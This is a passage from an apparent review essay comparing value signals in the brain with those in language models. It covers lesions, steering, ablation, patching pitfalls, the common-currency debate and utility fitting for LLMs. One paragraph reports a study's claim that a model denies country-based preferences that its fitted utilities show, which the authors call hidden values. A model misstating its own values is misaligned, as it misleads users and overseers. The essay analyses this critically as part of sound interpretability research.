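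Kuwabara and colleagues suspected that the 2017 experiment had not silenced the rats' neurons thoroughly enough. Viruses tend to infect rat neurons less reliably than mouse neurons, and the protein used in the rats is often less effective than the method used in the mice. The virus also had longer to take effect before the food-devaluation task, which served as a check, because the rats did the choice task first. Gardner's group instead proposed that practice explained the different results, since the mice had trained on only one pair of drinks and had little experience comparing different goods.

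The 2020 results largely resolve the objection about timing. Silencing disrupted the rats' choices when a pair was new but had no detectable effect in the same rats a few days later. If the virus had still been taking effect during the early tests, the disruption would have appeared later instead.

Two later studies make it unlikely that species explains the conflict. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that silencing part of the orbitofrontal cortex did impair choices in rats. The animals chose the larger reward less often, and their preferences between flavours no longer matched those on normal trials. They still responded faster to a single cue for a larger reward, so they hadn't forgotten what the cues meant. To keep the rats from forming habits, the researchers had trained them on one cue at a time and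 shown pairs only during testing. This fits the explanation from practice, but not perfectly, because test sessions could run to 600 trials and so gave these rats plenty of chances to practise too. The experiment also used a different protein and a slightly different part of the region.

Oyama, Majima and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior*, made neurons in monkeys sensitive to a drug, then used the drug to silence them. Two monkeys learned how many drops of juice, from one to five, each of five pictures brought, and then the order reversed. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex impaired choices only after the reversal. In a fitted learning model, the impairment came from slower updating of values, not from more random choice. But the pictures differed only in how much juice they brought, so, unlike in the stimulation experiment, the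 monkeys never had to trade one kind of good against another.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex can influence choices, and that choices depend on it mainly when values are new or have changed. These findings are compatible if several circuits can support a familiar choice, as Gardner's group proposes. A false signal from one circuit could then bias the decision even though the others could support the choice without that circuit. Other regions can also influence choices. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, electrically stimulating some sites in the ventral striatum made monkeys more likely to accept an object, while stimulating other sites made them less likely to, especially when the object had a middling value.

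### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even when damage changes behaviour, the reason can be hard to work out. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, from the MOS 6502 family used in early home computers and the Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

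They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others stopped none. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed. By the usual logic of lesion studies, those that stopped only Donkey Kong would count as "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and one game happened to need an operation that the other two didn't, though another game might. The lesions correctly showed that *Donkey Kong* depended on the transistor, but not what the transistor did. The 1,565 transistors whose loss made no difference weren't useless, since the test covered only whether three games would start.

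The experiment in which Xu and colleagues zeroed value neurons has the same problem, since the model could need those neurons for some general-purpose quantity rather than value. An appendix to the earlier version of their paper reports that zeroing value neurons in early layers also shifts the peaks and troughs of a "dopamine neuron" in a later layer, while zeroing random neurons hardly does. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of neuron are linked. But a model that can no longer solve a problem will write a different solution, with successes and mistakes in different places. A genuine prediction-error neuron would then change its activity even without a direct link to the value neurons.

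### Steering outside the normal range

Strong steering in a network, like strong current in a brain, can create a state that never occurs naturally, and the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the network normally works. In *Evaluating feature steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of steering 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet at different strengths. Many of the features related to social bias. Moderate steering changed the model's answers on tests of bias with little loss of general ability. Steering beyond a certain strength reduced that ability, sometimes until the model was unusable.

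*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive, which changes behaviour in misleading ways.

One safeguard is to express the strength of steering in natural units. If v has length 1, adding αv changes the activations' reading along v by α, so the researcher can compare α with the ordinary spread of that reading:

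$$\text{relative strength} = \frac{|\alpha|}{\text{SD}(v \cdot h)}$$

Here h is the vector of activations on ordinary text. If the reading has a standard deviation of 2, steering with α = 10 moves it by five standard deviations. An effect that appears at one standard deviation and grows steadily is better evidence about normal behaviour than one that appears only at five. Even a shift of one standard deviation may produce an unusual combination of this reading and the rest of the activations.

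### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a part the network normally uses if other parts compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed the output of one attention layer at a time from a language model that was recalling facts. Attention layers move information between tokens. After some removals, a later attention layer changed its output and partly compensated for the loss. Some networks are trained with random parts switched off, which would favour learning such backups, but this model was not.

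Part of this self-repair can occur because each layer rescales the activations to a standard size before using them. Suppose two components at right angles have lengths 3 and 4. Their sum has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 they contribute 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes the first, the second contributes 1 instead of 0.8, although its original length has not changed. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this rescaling accounts for some of the self-repair.

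A network can also hold the same information in several places from the start. After Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector, a new probe could still predict Gemma's preferences. Their ablation therefore shows that Gemma can choose without that one direction, but it may still need to represent preferences in some form. A stronger test would keep removing directions until no new probe could predict preferences, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions carrying as much activity.

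### Patching through an unused pathway

In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a network into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that copying only the part along a chosen direction can change the output through a pathway the network wasn't using, even though the copied value comes from a real run.

For example, suppose a network has two activations, x and y. Activation x is 1 for a good option and −1 for a bad one, but later layers ignore it. Activation y is 0 for both, but later layers would make the network choose the option if y rose to 1.

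| | x | y | Does the network choose it because of y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good option | 1 | 0 | No |
| Bad option | −1 | 0 | No |
| Bad option after the patch | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The last row shows the result of patching along the diagonal direction, in which x and y rise together. The good option has a higher reading in this direction because its x is higher. Copying that reading into the bad option raises both x and y by 1. The network then chooses the bad option, so the direction seems to carry the value the network uses, even though y did not distinguish good options from bad ones before the researcher intervened.

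Makelov and colleagues found such effects in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on a task where it must work out which of two people receives an object. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the paper's definition of an illusion would also rule out some sensible explanations. Both sides' concerns suggest measuring whether the part of the activations that later layers respond to also varies in ordinary runs.

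Steering can activate an unused pathway in the same way. Adding the preference vector changes Gemma's choices much more than removing it does, and either such a pathway or backup copies of the information could explain the difference.

### What the network experiments support

The table gives the main causal result for each signal and the claims it supports.

| Signal | Main causal evidence | Decoding | Influence | Dependence |
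|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vector (Gilg and colleagues) | Adding it to a task makes Gemma choose that task, but removing it hardly changes choices. | Yes | Yes, in Gemma | No |
| Value neurons (Xu and colleagues) | Zeroing them ruins performance on mathematics. | Yes | On performance, perhaps not through value | On the positions, not clearly on value |
| Dopamine neurons (Xu and colleagues) | Using their readings to select paragraphs improves answers, but leaves the network's activations alone. | Modest | Not shown | Not shown |
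| Value axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Steering changes backtracking and the length of programs, but doesn't make the model choose a steered option. | Yes, for confidence | Yes, on persistence | Not shown |
| Functional welfare axis (Han and colleagues) | Steering changes backtracking, refusals and stated confidence, even in a model that never saw the maze. | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

Influence can also be one-way. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared directions for confidence with directions for commitment to a proposed answer. Steering towards confidence made the model less likely to backtrack just after proposing an answer, but steering towards commitment had no comparable effect on the confidence the model reported. We would expect this if confidence affects several behaviours, including backtracking. The result also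 supports interpreting the value axis, which affects both backtracking and reported confidence, as closer to confidence than to a switch for backtracking.

### Testing the method on a known agent

Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on artificial systems whose workings are known before trusting them on brains. For value signals, researchers can train an agent with a reward function they wrote themselves, in a world small enough that they can calculate the exact value of every situation. They can then run the whole procedure, from probing to ablation, and check its conclusions.

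The test needs at least two agents. One chooses the action with the highest action value. The other is an actor-critic agent with separate networks for the actor and the critic. After training, only the actor chooses actions, and the critic's estimates no longer affect behaviour.

| Test on the value estimates | Agent that compares action values | Trained actor with a separate critic |
|---|---|---|
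| Can a probe read them? | Yes | Yes, in the critic |
| Do choices change if a researcher alters them? | Yes, if the order of the actions changes | No |
| Do choices suffer without them? | Yes | No |

A sound method should reproduce both columns. A harder test would use an actor and critic that share layers, as they do in many real agents. Both may rely on information about the goal's location, so removing the "value direction" from a shared layer could damage the actor even though it never uses the critic's estimate. Concluding from that damage that the actor depends on value would repeat the mistake of the search for the Donkey Kong transistor.

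*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) carried out parts of this programme on an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is for reaching a coin. The agent's network produced both a policy and a value estimate. The researchers identified features that responded to particular hazards, such as buzzsaws, then edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to one hazard at a time. The edited agents failed much more often, mainly because of the hazard they could no longer detect, which confirmed what the features did.

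In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes to read the planned moves of an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They then used the probes' directions to change the plan, and the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. They studied plans, but the same steps would work for values.

A method that works on a small game-playing agent might not work on a language model, which has far more layers and many more ways to store the same information. As an intermediate step, researchers could test the method in the text mazes that Han, Li and their colleagues used. The rewards there are known, so researchers can calculate the value of each tile under the model's current policy. They can also train one version of the model to state action values before it moves and another to move without stating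 them. They could then check whether the method detects the difference between the two versions before applying it to ordinary conversations, where nobody knows the right answer.

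## Is there one scale on which everything is valued?

People choose between things that have no unit in common, such as an hour's sleep, a pizza and a visit to a museum. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain does this by assigning each option a value on a single internal scale and comparing the values. Levy and Glimcher, who defended the hypothesis in 2012, argued that the brain would need such a scale because "just counting will not help" when options differ in kind (quoted in Williams).

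Researchers can compare the brain's value signal for a pizza with its signal for a museum only if both are on the same scale. Likewise, they can compare a language model's value signals for a poem and a spreadsheet only if the model puts both on the same scale.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, adds that a common currency has to represent how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. An agent could choose without this information, for example by ranking its options or repeating whatever it did most often before.

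### A summary of choices or a cause of them

If someone can compare any two options and never chooses in circles (A over B, B over C, but C over A), an economist can assign each option a number, its utility, so that the person always picks the option with the higher number. These numbers summarise the choices and need not exist inside the chooser. Sripada calls such a scale an axiomatic common currency. A mechanistic common currency is a quantity inside the chooser that helps cause the choice.

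Suppose an animal always goes to the safer of two feeding sites and compares the food only when both are equally safe. It prefers a safe site with three berries to a safe site with one, and either of them to a dangerous site with 50. These choices are consistent, so we can give the three sites utilities of 3, 2 and 1, though 300, 2 and 1 would describe the choices just as well. But the animal never weighed berries against danger, so consistent choices are evidence only for the axiomatic kind of currency.

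Inconsistent choices don't rule out the mechanistic kind of scale, either. A brain could compute and compare values yet prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the values shift with context. Sripada relies on this point to answer critics who cite people's irrational choices.

A theoretical argument for a mechanistic scale, known as "How else?", is that it saves effort. Without one, an agent would need a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods, or 45 rates for 10 goods and 4,950 for 100. Many of these rates would have to change whenever one of the goods did.

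Hayden and Niv reply that people can compare options one attribute at a time, as in the priority heuristic. People tend to search this way in laboratory studies that let them choose what information to see. Sripada points out that many models of such comparisons still add up an option's advantages on different attributes, such as a car's cost, safety and style, which requires a common scale. This answers Hayden and Niv only where the chooser does add up the advantages, and the animal that puts safety first does not add them up.

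### One code for snacks and money

The meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues found that money and food activate the same parts of the striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This overlap is weaker evidence for a common scale than it seems, because a single voxel could contain some neurons that track the value of food and others that track the value of money.

In 2013, researchers used a classifier to look for a shared value code in the brain. They scanned 13 people who were bidding up to €4 for food, monetary gambles and non-food consumer goods ("trinkets"). They trained the classifier to tell high-value items from low-value ones in one category, then tested it on another. If the brain valued food and trinkets in separate codes, a classifier trained on food should fail on trinkets.

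In part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the classifier worked for all six combinations of training category and test category. The researchers had already removed the overall rise in activity with value, so the classifier had to rely on the finer pattern across voxels. Lower down, in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, they found one area that encoded the value of food only and another, further forward, that encoded the value of trinkets only.

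The brain may need both a code for specific goods and a code for value on a common scale. Thirst makes a soda more attractive and salted peanuts less attractive, so the brain has to keep track of specific goods before it can put them on a common scale.

The evidence for the shared code has two weaknesses. First, roughly a quarter of the bids were zero, and a zero bid required no button press, so the classifier might have detected preparation to press. When the researchers left out the zero bids, they found the shared code again, but only at a threshold that did not correct for the number of tests. It also appeared in an older data set in which every bid required a button press. Second, no item had a negative value, so the shared code might represent salience, which would also carry over from food to trinkets.

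### Which reward, or how much it is worth?

The codes that don't carry over may mean that orbitofrontal activity mainly represents which outcome is coming. Hayden and Niv cite a 2013 experiment by Klein-Flügge and colleagues that measured responses to an outcome's identity and value separately and found that orbitofrontal activity followed identity.

An experimenter can separate identity codes from value codes by offering different rewards that the subject values equally, then changing the value of one. A pure identity code should distinguish apple juice from grape juice even when the subject likes them equally, and should not change when the subject has had enough apple juice. A pure value code should respond equally to both juices at first, then change its response to apple juice as the subject tires of it. The monkeys' satiety experiments count against a pure identity code, because responses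 to a food fell as the animal became full. The codes for food and trinkets look like a mixture, since they depend on both the kind of good and its value.

Lesions in rats suggest that the identity of a reward plays a similar role. According to Stott and Redish, rats need the ventral striatum whenever they compare values, whether they are choosing between one apple and three or between apples and oranges, but they need the orbitofrontal cortex only when the reward's flavour or identity matters.

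The brain might also use more than one scale. In a talk hosted by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in April 2026, India Pinhorn described two experiments in which 190 people judged information, art and material goods. Their judgments reduced to two independent kinds of value. Intrinsic value came from an item's effect on the person's thoughts or aesthetic experience, and extrinsic value from its usefulness for acting on the world. Both influenced choices, but brain scans showed only intrinsic value in the striatum, ventromedial prefrontal cortex and orbitofrontal cortex. Extrinsic value appeared in other regions, including the posterior cingulate cortex and insula.

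This result is compatible with a common currency elsewhere in the brain, because something has to combine the two kinds of value if both influence a single choice. The scans also covered only information and art, and left out the material goods, for which usefulness probably matters most.

Stott and Redish see a more general problem in the number of value signals, which researchers have found even in the primary visual cortex. If these signals sometimes rank options differently, the brain needs a way to settle the conflict. Sripada suggests that the brain could use a common currency here too, to compare whole systems or strategies instead of individual options.

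### The same reward, a different response

In Tremblay and Schultz's 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This seems to contradict the idea of a common currency, because a reward's value on a fixed scale shouldn't depend on what else is available.

Range adaptation is one explanation. In the formula Padoa-Schioppa used for orbitofrontal neurons, the firing rate depends on a reward's value divided by the range of values on offer. The table shows a neuron that fires at 5 spikes per second for a worthless offer and 25 for the best available.

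| Value of the reward | Firing rate when values run from 0 to 4 | Firing rate when values run from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 25 | 13 |
| 6 | Not on offer | 17 |
| 10 | Not on offer | 25 |

The reward in the first session was worth 3 and the reward in the second was worth 6, but a researcher who recorded 20 spikes per second in the first session and 17 in the second might conclude that the first reward was worth more.

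Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain why a brain would adapt its value signals to the range of values on offer. The same person may choose between ice creams at one moment and cars at another. Suppose a neuron that can fire up to 100 times per second had to cover everything up to a $30,000 car on one fixed scale. Each extra spike per second would stand for $300, and the neuron couldn't distinguish a $3 ice cream from a $5 one. Adapting to the range uses the neuron's limited output more efficiently.

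In a related model, divisive normalisation, the response to each option depends on the total value of the options:

$$R_i = R_{\max}\,\frac{V_i}{\sigma + \sum_j V_j}$$

V_i is the option's own value, the sum runs over all the options, R_max is the highest possible response, and σ is a constant. With R_max at 100 and σ at 1, options worth 5 and 4 produce responses of 50 and 40. Adding a third option worth 10 lowers those responses to 25 and 20. The order stays the same, but the gap between the two original options shrinks from 10 to 5. If the neurons are noisy, the chooser will confuse those two options more often. A brain with a common scale could therefore show some of the context effects that critics cite as evidence against such a scale.

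Hayden and Niv prefer a different explanation, that the neurons encode relative preference. On this view, the activity shows which option is better after the brain has compared them, so it couldn't be the input to that comparison.

An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by keeping the range fixed and changing only the alternative. Suppose values in a session run from 0 to 4, and a reward worth 2 is paired with one worth 1 or one worth 3, in random order. The neuron in the table should fire at 15 spikes per second in both cases. A neuron that encodes preference should fire more when the alternative is worth 1 than when it is worth 3.

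Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found cells that responded to a juice in the same way whichever juice was the alternative, which supports range adaptation. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think range adaptation also explains Tremblay and Schultz's results. Hayden and Niv cite experiments that presented two offers one after the other. Activity tracked the value of the first offer until the second appeared, then tracked the difference between the two values. Even the response to the first offer contained information about how likely the animal was to choose it. These experiments included areas outside the orbitofrontal cortex, so different areas may use different codes.

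The explanations have very different consequences for anyone comparing readings from two settings. If the neurons adapt to the range, a researcher who knows the range can undo the adaptation:

$$V = \Delta V \times \frac{\text{firing rate} - c_0}{\Delta}$$

In the second session, a rate of 17 gives 10 × 12/20 = 6, the correct value. If the neurons encode relative preference, no such correction exists, because the reading shows only that an option is the better of those on offer, not how it compares with options offered elsewhere.

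Recordings from people suggest that the brain also tracks context. Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, recorded from 166 orbitofrontal sites in 20 people with epilepsy who were bidding on snacks. People tended to bid more after a high bid on the previous snack, although the order was random. Some sites tracked the value of the current snack, others that of the previous one, and only a few tracked both. Each site reflects the activity of many neurons, so single neurons could still respond to both.

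A probe's readings from a language model might need a similar correction. Researchers could check by placing the same task alongside better tasks in some prompts and worse tasks in others, then seeing whether its score changes.

### Two small drinks or one large one

Hayden and Niv propose testing for a basic mathematical property of value, that it adds up. In Rich and Wallis's experiment, the pictures' four levels of value were 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.30 ml of juice. Hayden and Niv would combine two 0.05 ml pictures into a single offer that the monkey has never seen. If the neurons encode value, their activity should resemble the activity for one 0.10 ml picture. If they encode which picture or outcome is coming, there is no reason to expect this resemblance.

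Both offers contain 0.10 ml of juice in total, so the test doesn't depend on twice as much juice being worth twice as much. If each extra drop is worth less than the last, this affects both offers equally.

When Hayden and Niv proposed this test in 2021, they knew of no one who had run it. Passing it wouldn't be conclusive, because a neuron that tracked only the total volume of juice would also pass. A better version would mix two drinks. For the monkey that valued a drop of water at 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid, an offer of one drop of water and two of Kool-Aid should produce the same activity as an offer of 6.1 drops of Kool-Aid, assuming that having one drink doesn't change the value of the other. The experimenter should also check that the monkey chooses the two offers equally often, and add a worthless picture to the Kool-Aid-only offer so that both offers have the same number of pictures.

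### A currency for learning

Hayden and Niv's main example of an agent that chooses without assigning values to its options is one that learns a policy directly, by strengthening actions that turn out well. Sripada gives two reasons why such an agent still relies on a common currency. One is that an optimal policy shows which actions have the highest expected value. This is true, but it doesn't meet Sripada's own definition of a common currency, because the policy doesn't show how much better those actions are.

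The other reason is stronger. The agent adjusts each action according to the total reward that follows it. If food, safety and company all count towards that total, the agent needs a common scale while it learns, even if it doesn't use that scale when it chooses. Hayden and Niv concede that adding up different kinds of reward presupposes a common currency, though not necessarily one with the consistency that economists expect.

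Much of the disagreement is therefore about when the brain uses the scale. If the brain uses it only during learning, researchers should find the signal when outcomes arrive, but might not find it while the animal is comparing its options.

### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the economists' method to 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked the models which of two events they would prefer. They fitted utilities to the answers with the same bell-curve model that Gilg and colleagues later used for the preference vector.

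The answers were consistent enough for this to work well, especially in larger models. Random preferences would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' preferences were circular for fewer than 1%.

Other tests examined whether the sizes of the utilities were meaningful. If a model's utility is 0 for receiving nothing and 1 for receiving $100, its utility for an even chance of either should be 0.5. Larger models followed this rule more closely. The rule also roughly held when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, its utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by the chances it gave them.

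Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence than the fit, because the utilities predicted answers in a different format. But a model could give matching answers because it has learned which paintings people treasure, without comparing paintings and parrots on a common scale.

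The study's best-known result concerns exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of different numbers of each good, such as lives saved in a country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Small changes in the fit can alter such figures a great deal. If two goods, X and Y, have the same slope a, the number of units of X worth one unit of Y is

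$$N = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

When b_Y − b_X is 2.3 and a is 1, the rate is 10 to 1. If a is 0.5, the rate is 100 to 1. The slope a measures how much the model's answers depend on the number of lives, so a model whose answers changed little with that number would appear to make extreme trades. The calculation doesn't establish what the model would do if it had to make such a trade. When asked directly, the model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden values, but it could also mean that the model's preferences depend on how researchers ask.

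### How coherent are the preferences?

Fitting utilities to a model's choices can make its preferences look more coherent than they are. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. If a model picks an outcome 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the combined figure is 60%. That looks like a mild preference for the outcome, although the order affected the answers more than the content did. The format also forces a model to choose even when it has no preference.

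Repeating the procedure doesn't solve this problem either. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that utilities fitted to a model's choices between tasks correlated at 0.94 with those from repeat runs. The measurement is therefore reliable, but it could still depend on the form of the question.

A better check is to measure the same preferences in a different way. Hayden and Niv note that different methods should give matching values if people consult a single value function, but they often don't. Some psychologists conclude that people construct their preferences when asked. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) ask whether people have a common currency of value at all.

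### Experiences above and below zero

Ren, Li and colleagues made such a comparison for language models in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). They tried to measure "experienced utility", meaning how good or bad an experience is for the model, without assuming that the model is conscious. As Williams describes, they gave 56 models pairs of experiences, including transcripts of conversations laid out as though the model had taken part. They asked each model which experience had made it "more happy / less sad", and fitted utilities to the answers. They also asked models to rate single experiences from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the ratings correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.47 on average. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models, but the average correlation is low enough that the form of the question could still matter a lot.

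The researchers also estimated a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Choices between pairs alone can't determine this point. The Center for AI Safety lists average scores for different kinds of conversation, including +2.30 for positive personal reflection, +0.70 for coding, −0.33 for tedious tasks and −1.63 for attempts to get around the model's safety rules.

Another test, similar to one Hayden and Niv proposed for the brain, used bundles of several experiences. If the scores are additive, a bundle of positive personal reflection and an attempt to get around the safety rules is worth 0.67. Formatting data (+0.50) and legal tasks (+0.13) are together worth 0.63, so a model should be almost indifferent between the two bundles. A ranking alone couldn't predict this, because the first bundle contains both the best and the worst of the four experiences. According to Williams,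 the results suggested that the utilities reflect size as well as order. But the test used the models' answers, whereas Hayden and Niv proposed measuring neural activity. Researchers could run the equivalent test on a model by checking whether a probe gives a bundle the same reading as a single experience of equal worth.

Ren and colleagues trained probes on 12 of the models. The probes correctly predicted 82.9% of the choices, compared with 84.6% for the fitted utilities. Guessing would get 50%, so the probes achieved about 95% of the fitted utilities' advantage over chance. The activations clearly contain information that predicts the choices, but a probe could do well by recognising types of conversation that the model tends to rate highly.

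The evidence for a single scale is also narrower than the variety of experiences suggests. The researchers used text, images and audio but compared each experience only with others of the same type, so they did not test whether a model values a picture and a conversation on the same scale.

### Which scales produce choices?

Williams applies Sripada's distinction between axiomatic and mechanistic currencies to these studies. The pairwise answers that Ren and colleagues collected can establish only an axiomatic currency. Their probes provide some support for a mechanistic one, but the researchers didn't steer the models along the probes' directions to see whether the models' choices changed.

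The researchers tested whether the utilities were related to the models' behavior. They gave each model a tool for ending a conversation, and models tended to use it more in conversations with low utility, though the tendency was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams suggests that a model may instead have learned that some requests are inappropriate, which could make it both end the conversation and report that it was unhappy.

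Han and colleagues compare their functional welfare axis to the brain's common currency, but Williams points out that a currency also has to be used, either to compare options now or to learn for later. Han and colleagues didn't look for separate values for the options. Their maze training gives no evidence of learning through the axis either, because the rewards came from outside the model and changed its weights directly.

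Williams considers the preference vector the best evidence so far for a scale that helps produce choices. It is at most part of the mechanism, since steering with it failed in Qwen and ablating it barely affected Gemma. Even a complete mechanism of this kind would be only weak evidence that a model has anything like pleasure, because a bored participant in an economics experiment can keep track of changing values without enjoying them.

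Steering could provide a stricter test of whether the vector acts as a single scale. Suppose a model prefers writing a poem to translating a letter, and translating a letter to filling in a spreadsheet. Let α be the amount of steering that makes the model choose two tasks equally often. If all three tasks are on one scale, the amounts should add up:

$$\alpha_{\text{poem, letter}} + \alpha_{\text{letter, spreadsheet}} = \alpha_{\text{poem, spreadsheet}}$$

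If the first two amounts are 2 and 3, the third should be 5. This is like multiplying the monkeys' exchange rates between juices, but it tests the signal researchers are manipulating as well as the choices. If the amounts didn't add up even with moderate steering, the vector could still influence each choice, but the same amount of it would be worth more in some comparisons than in others.
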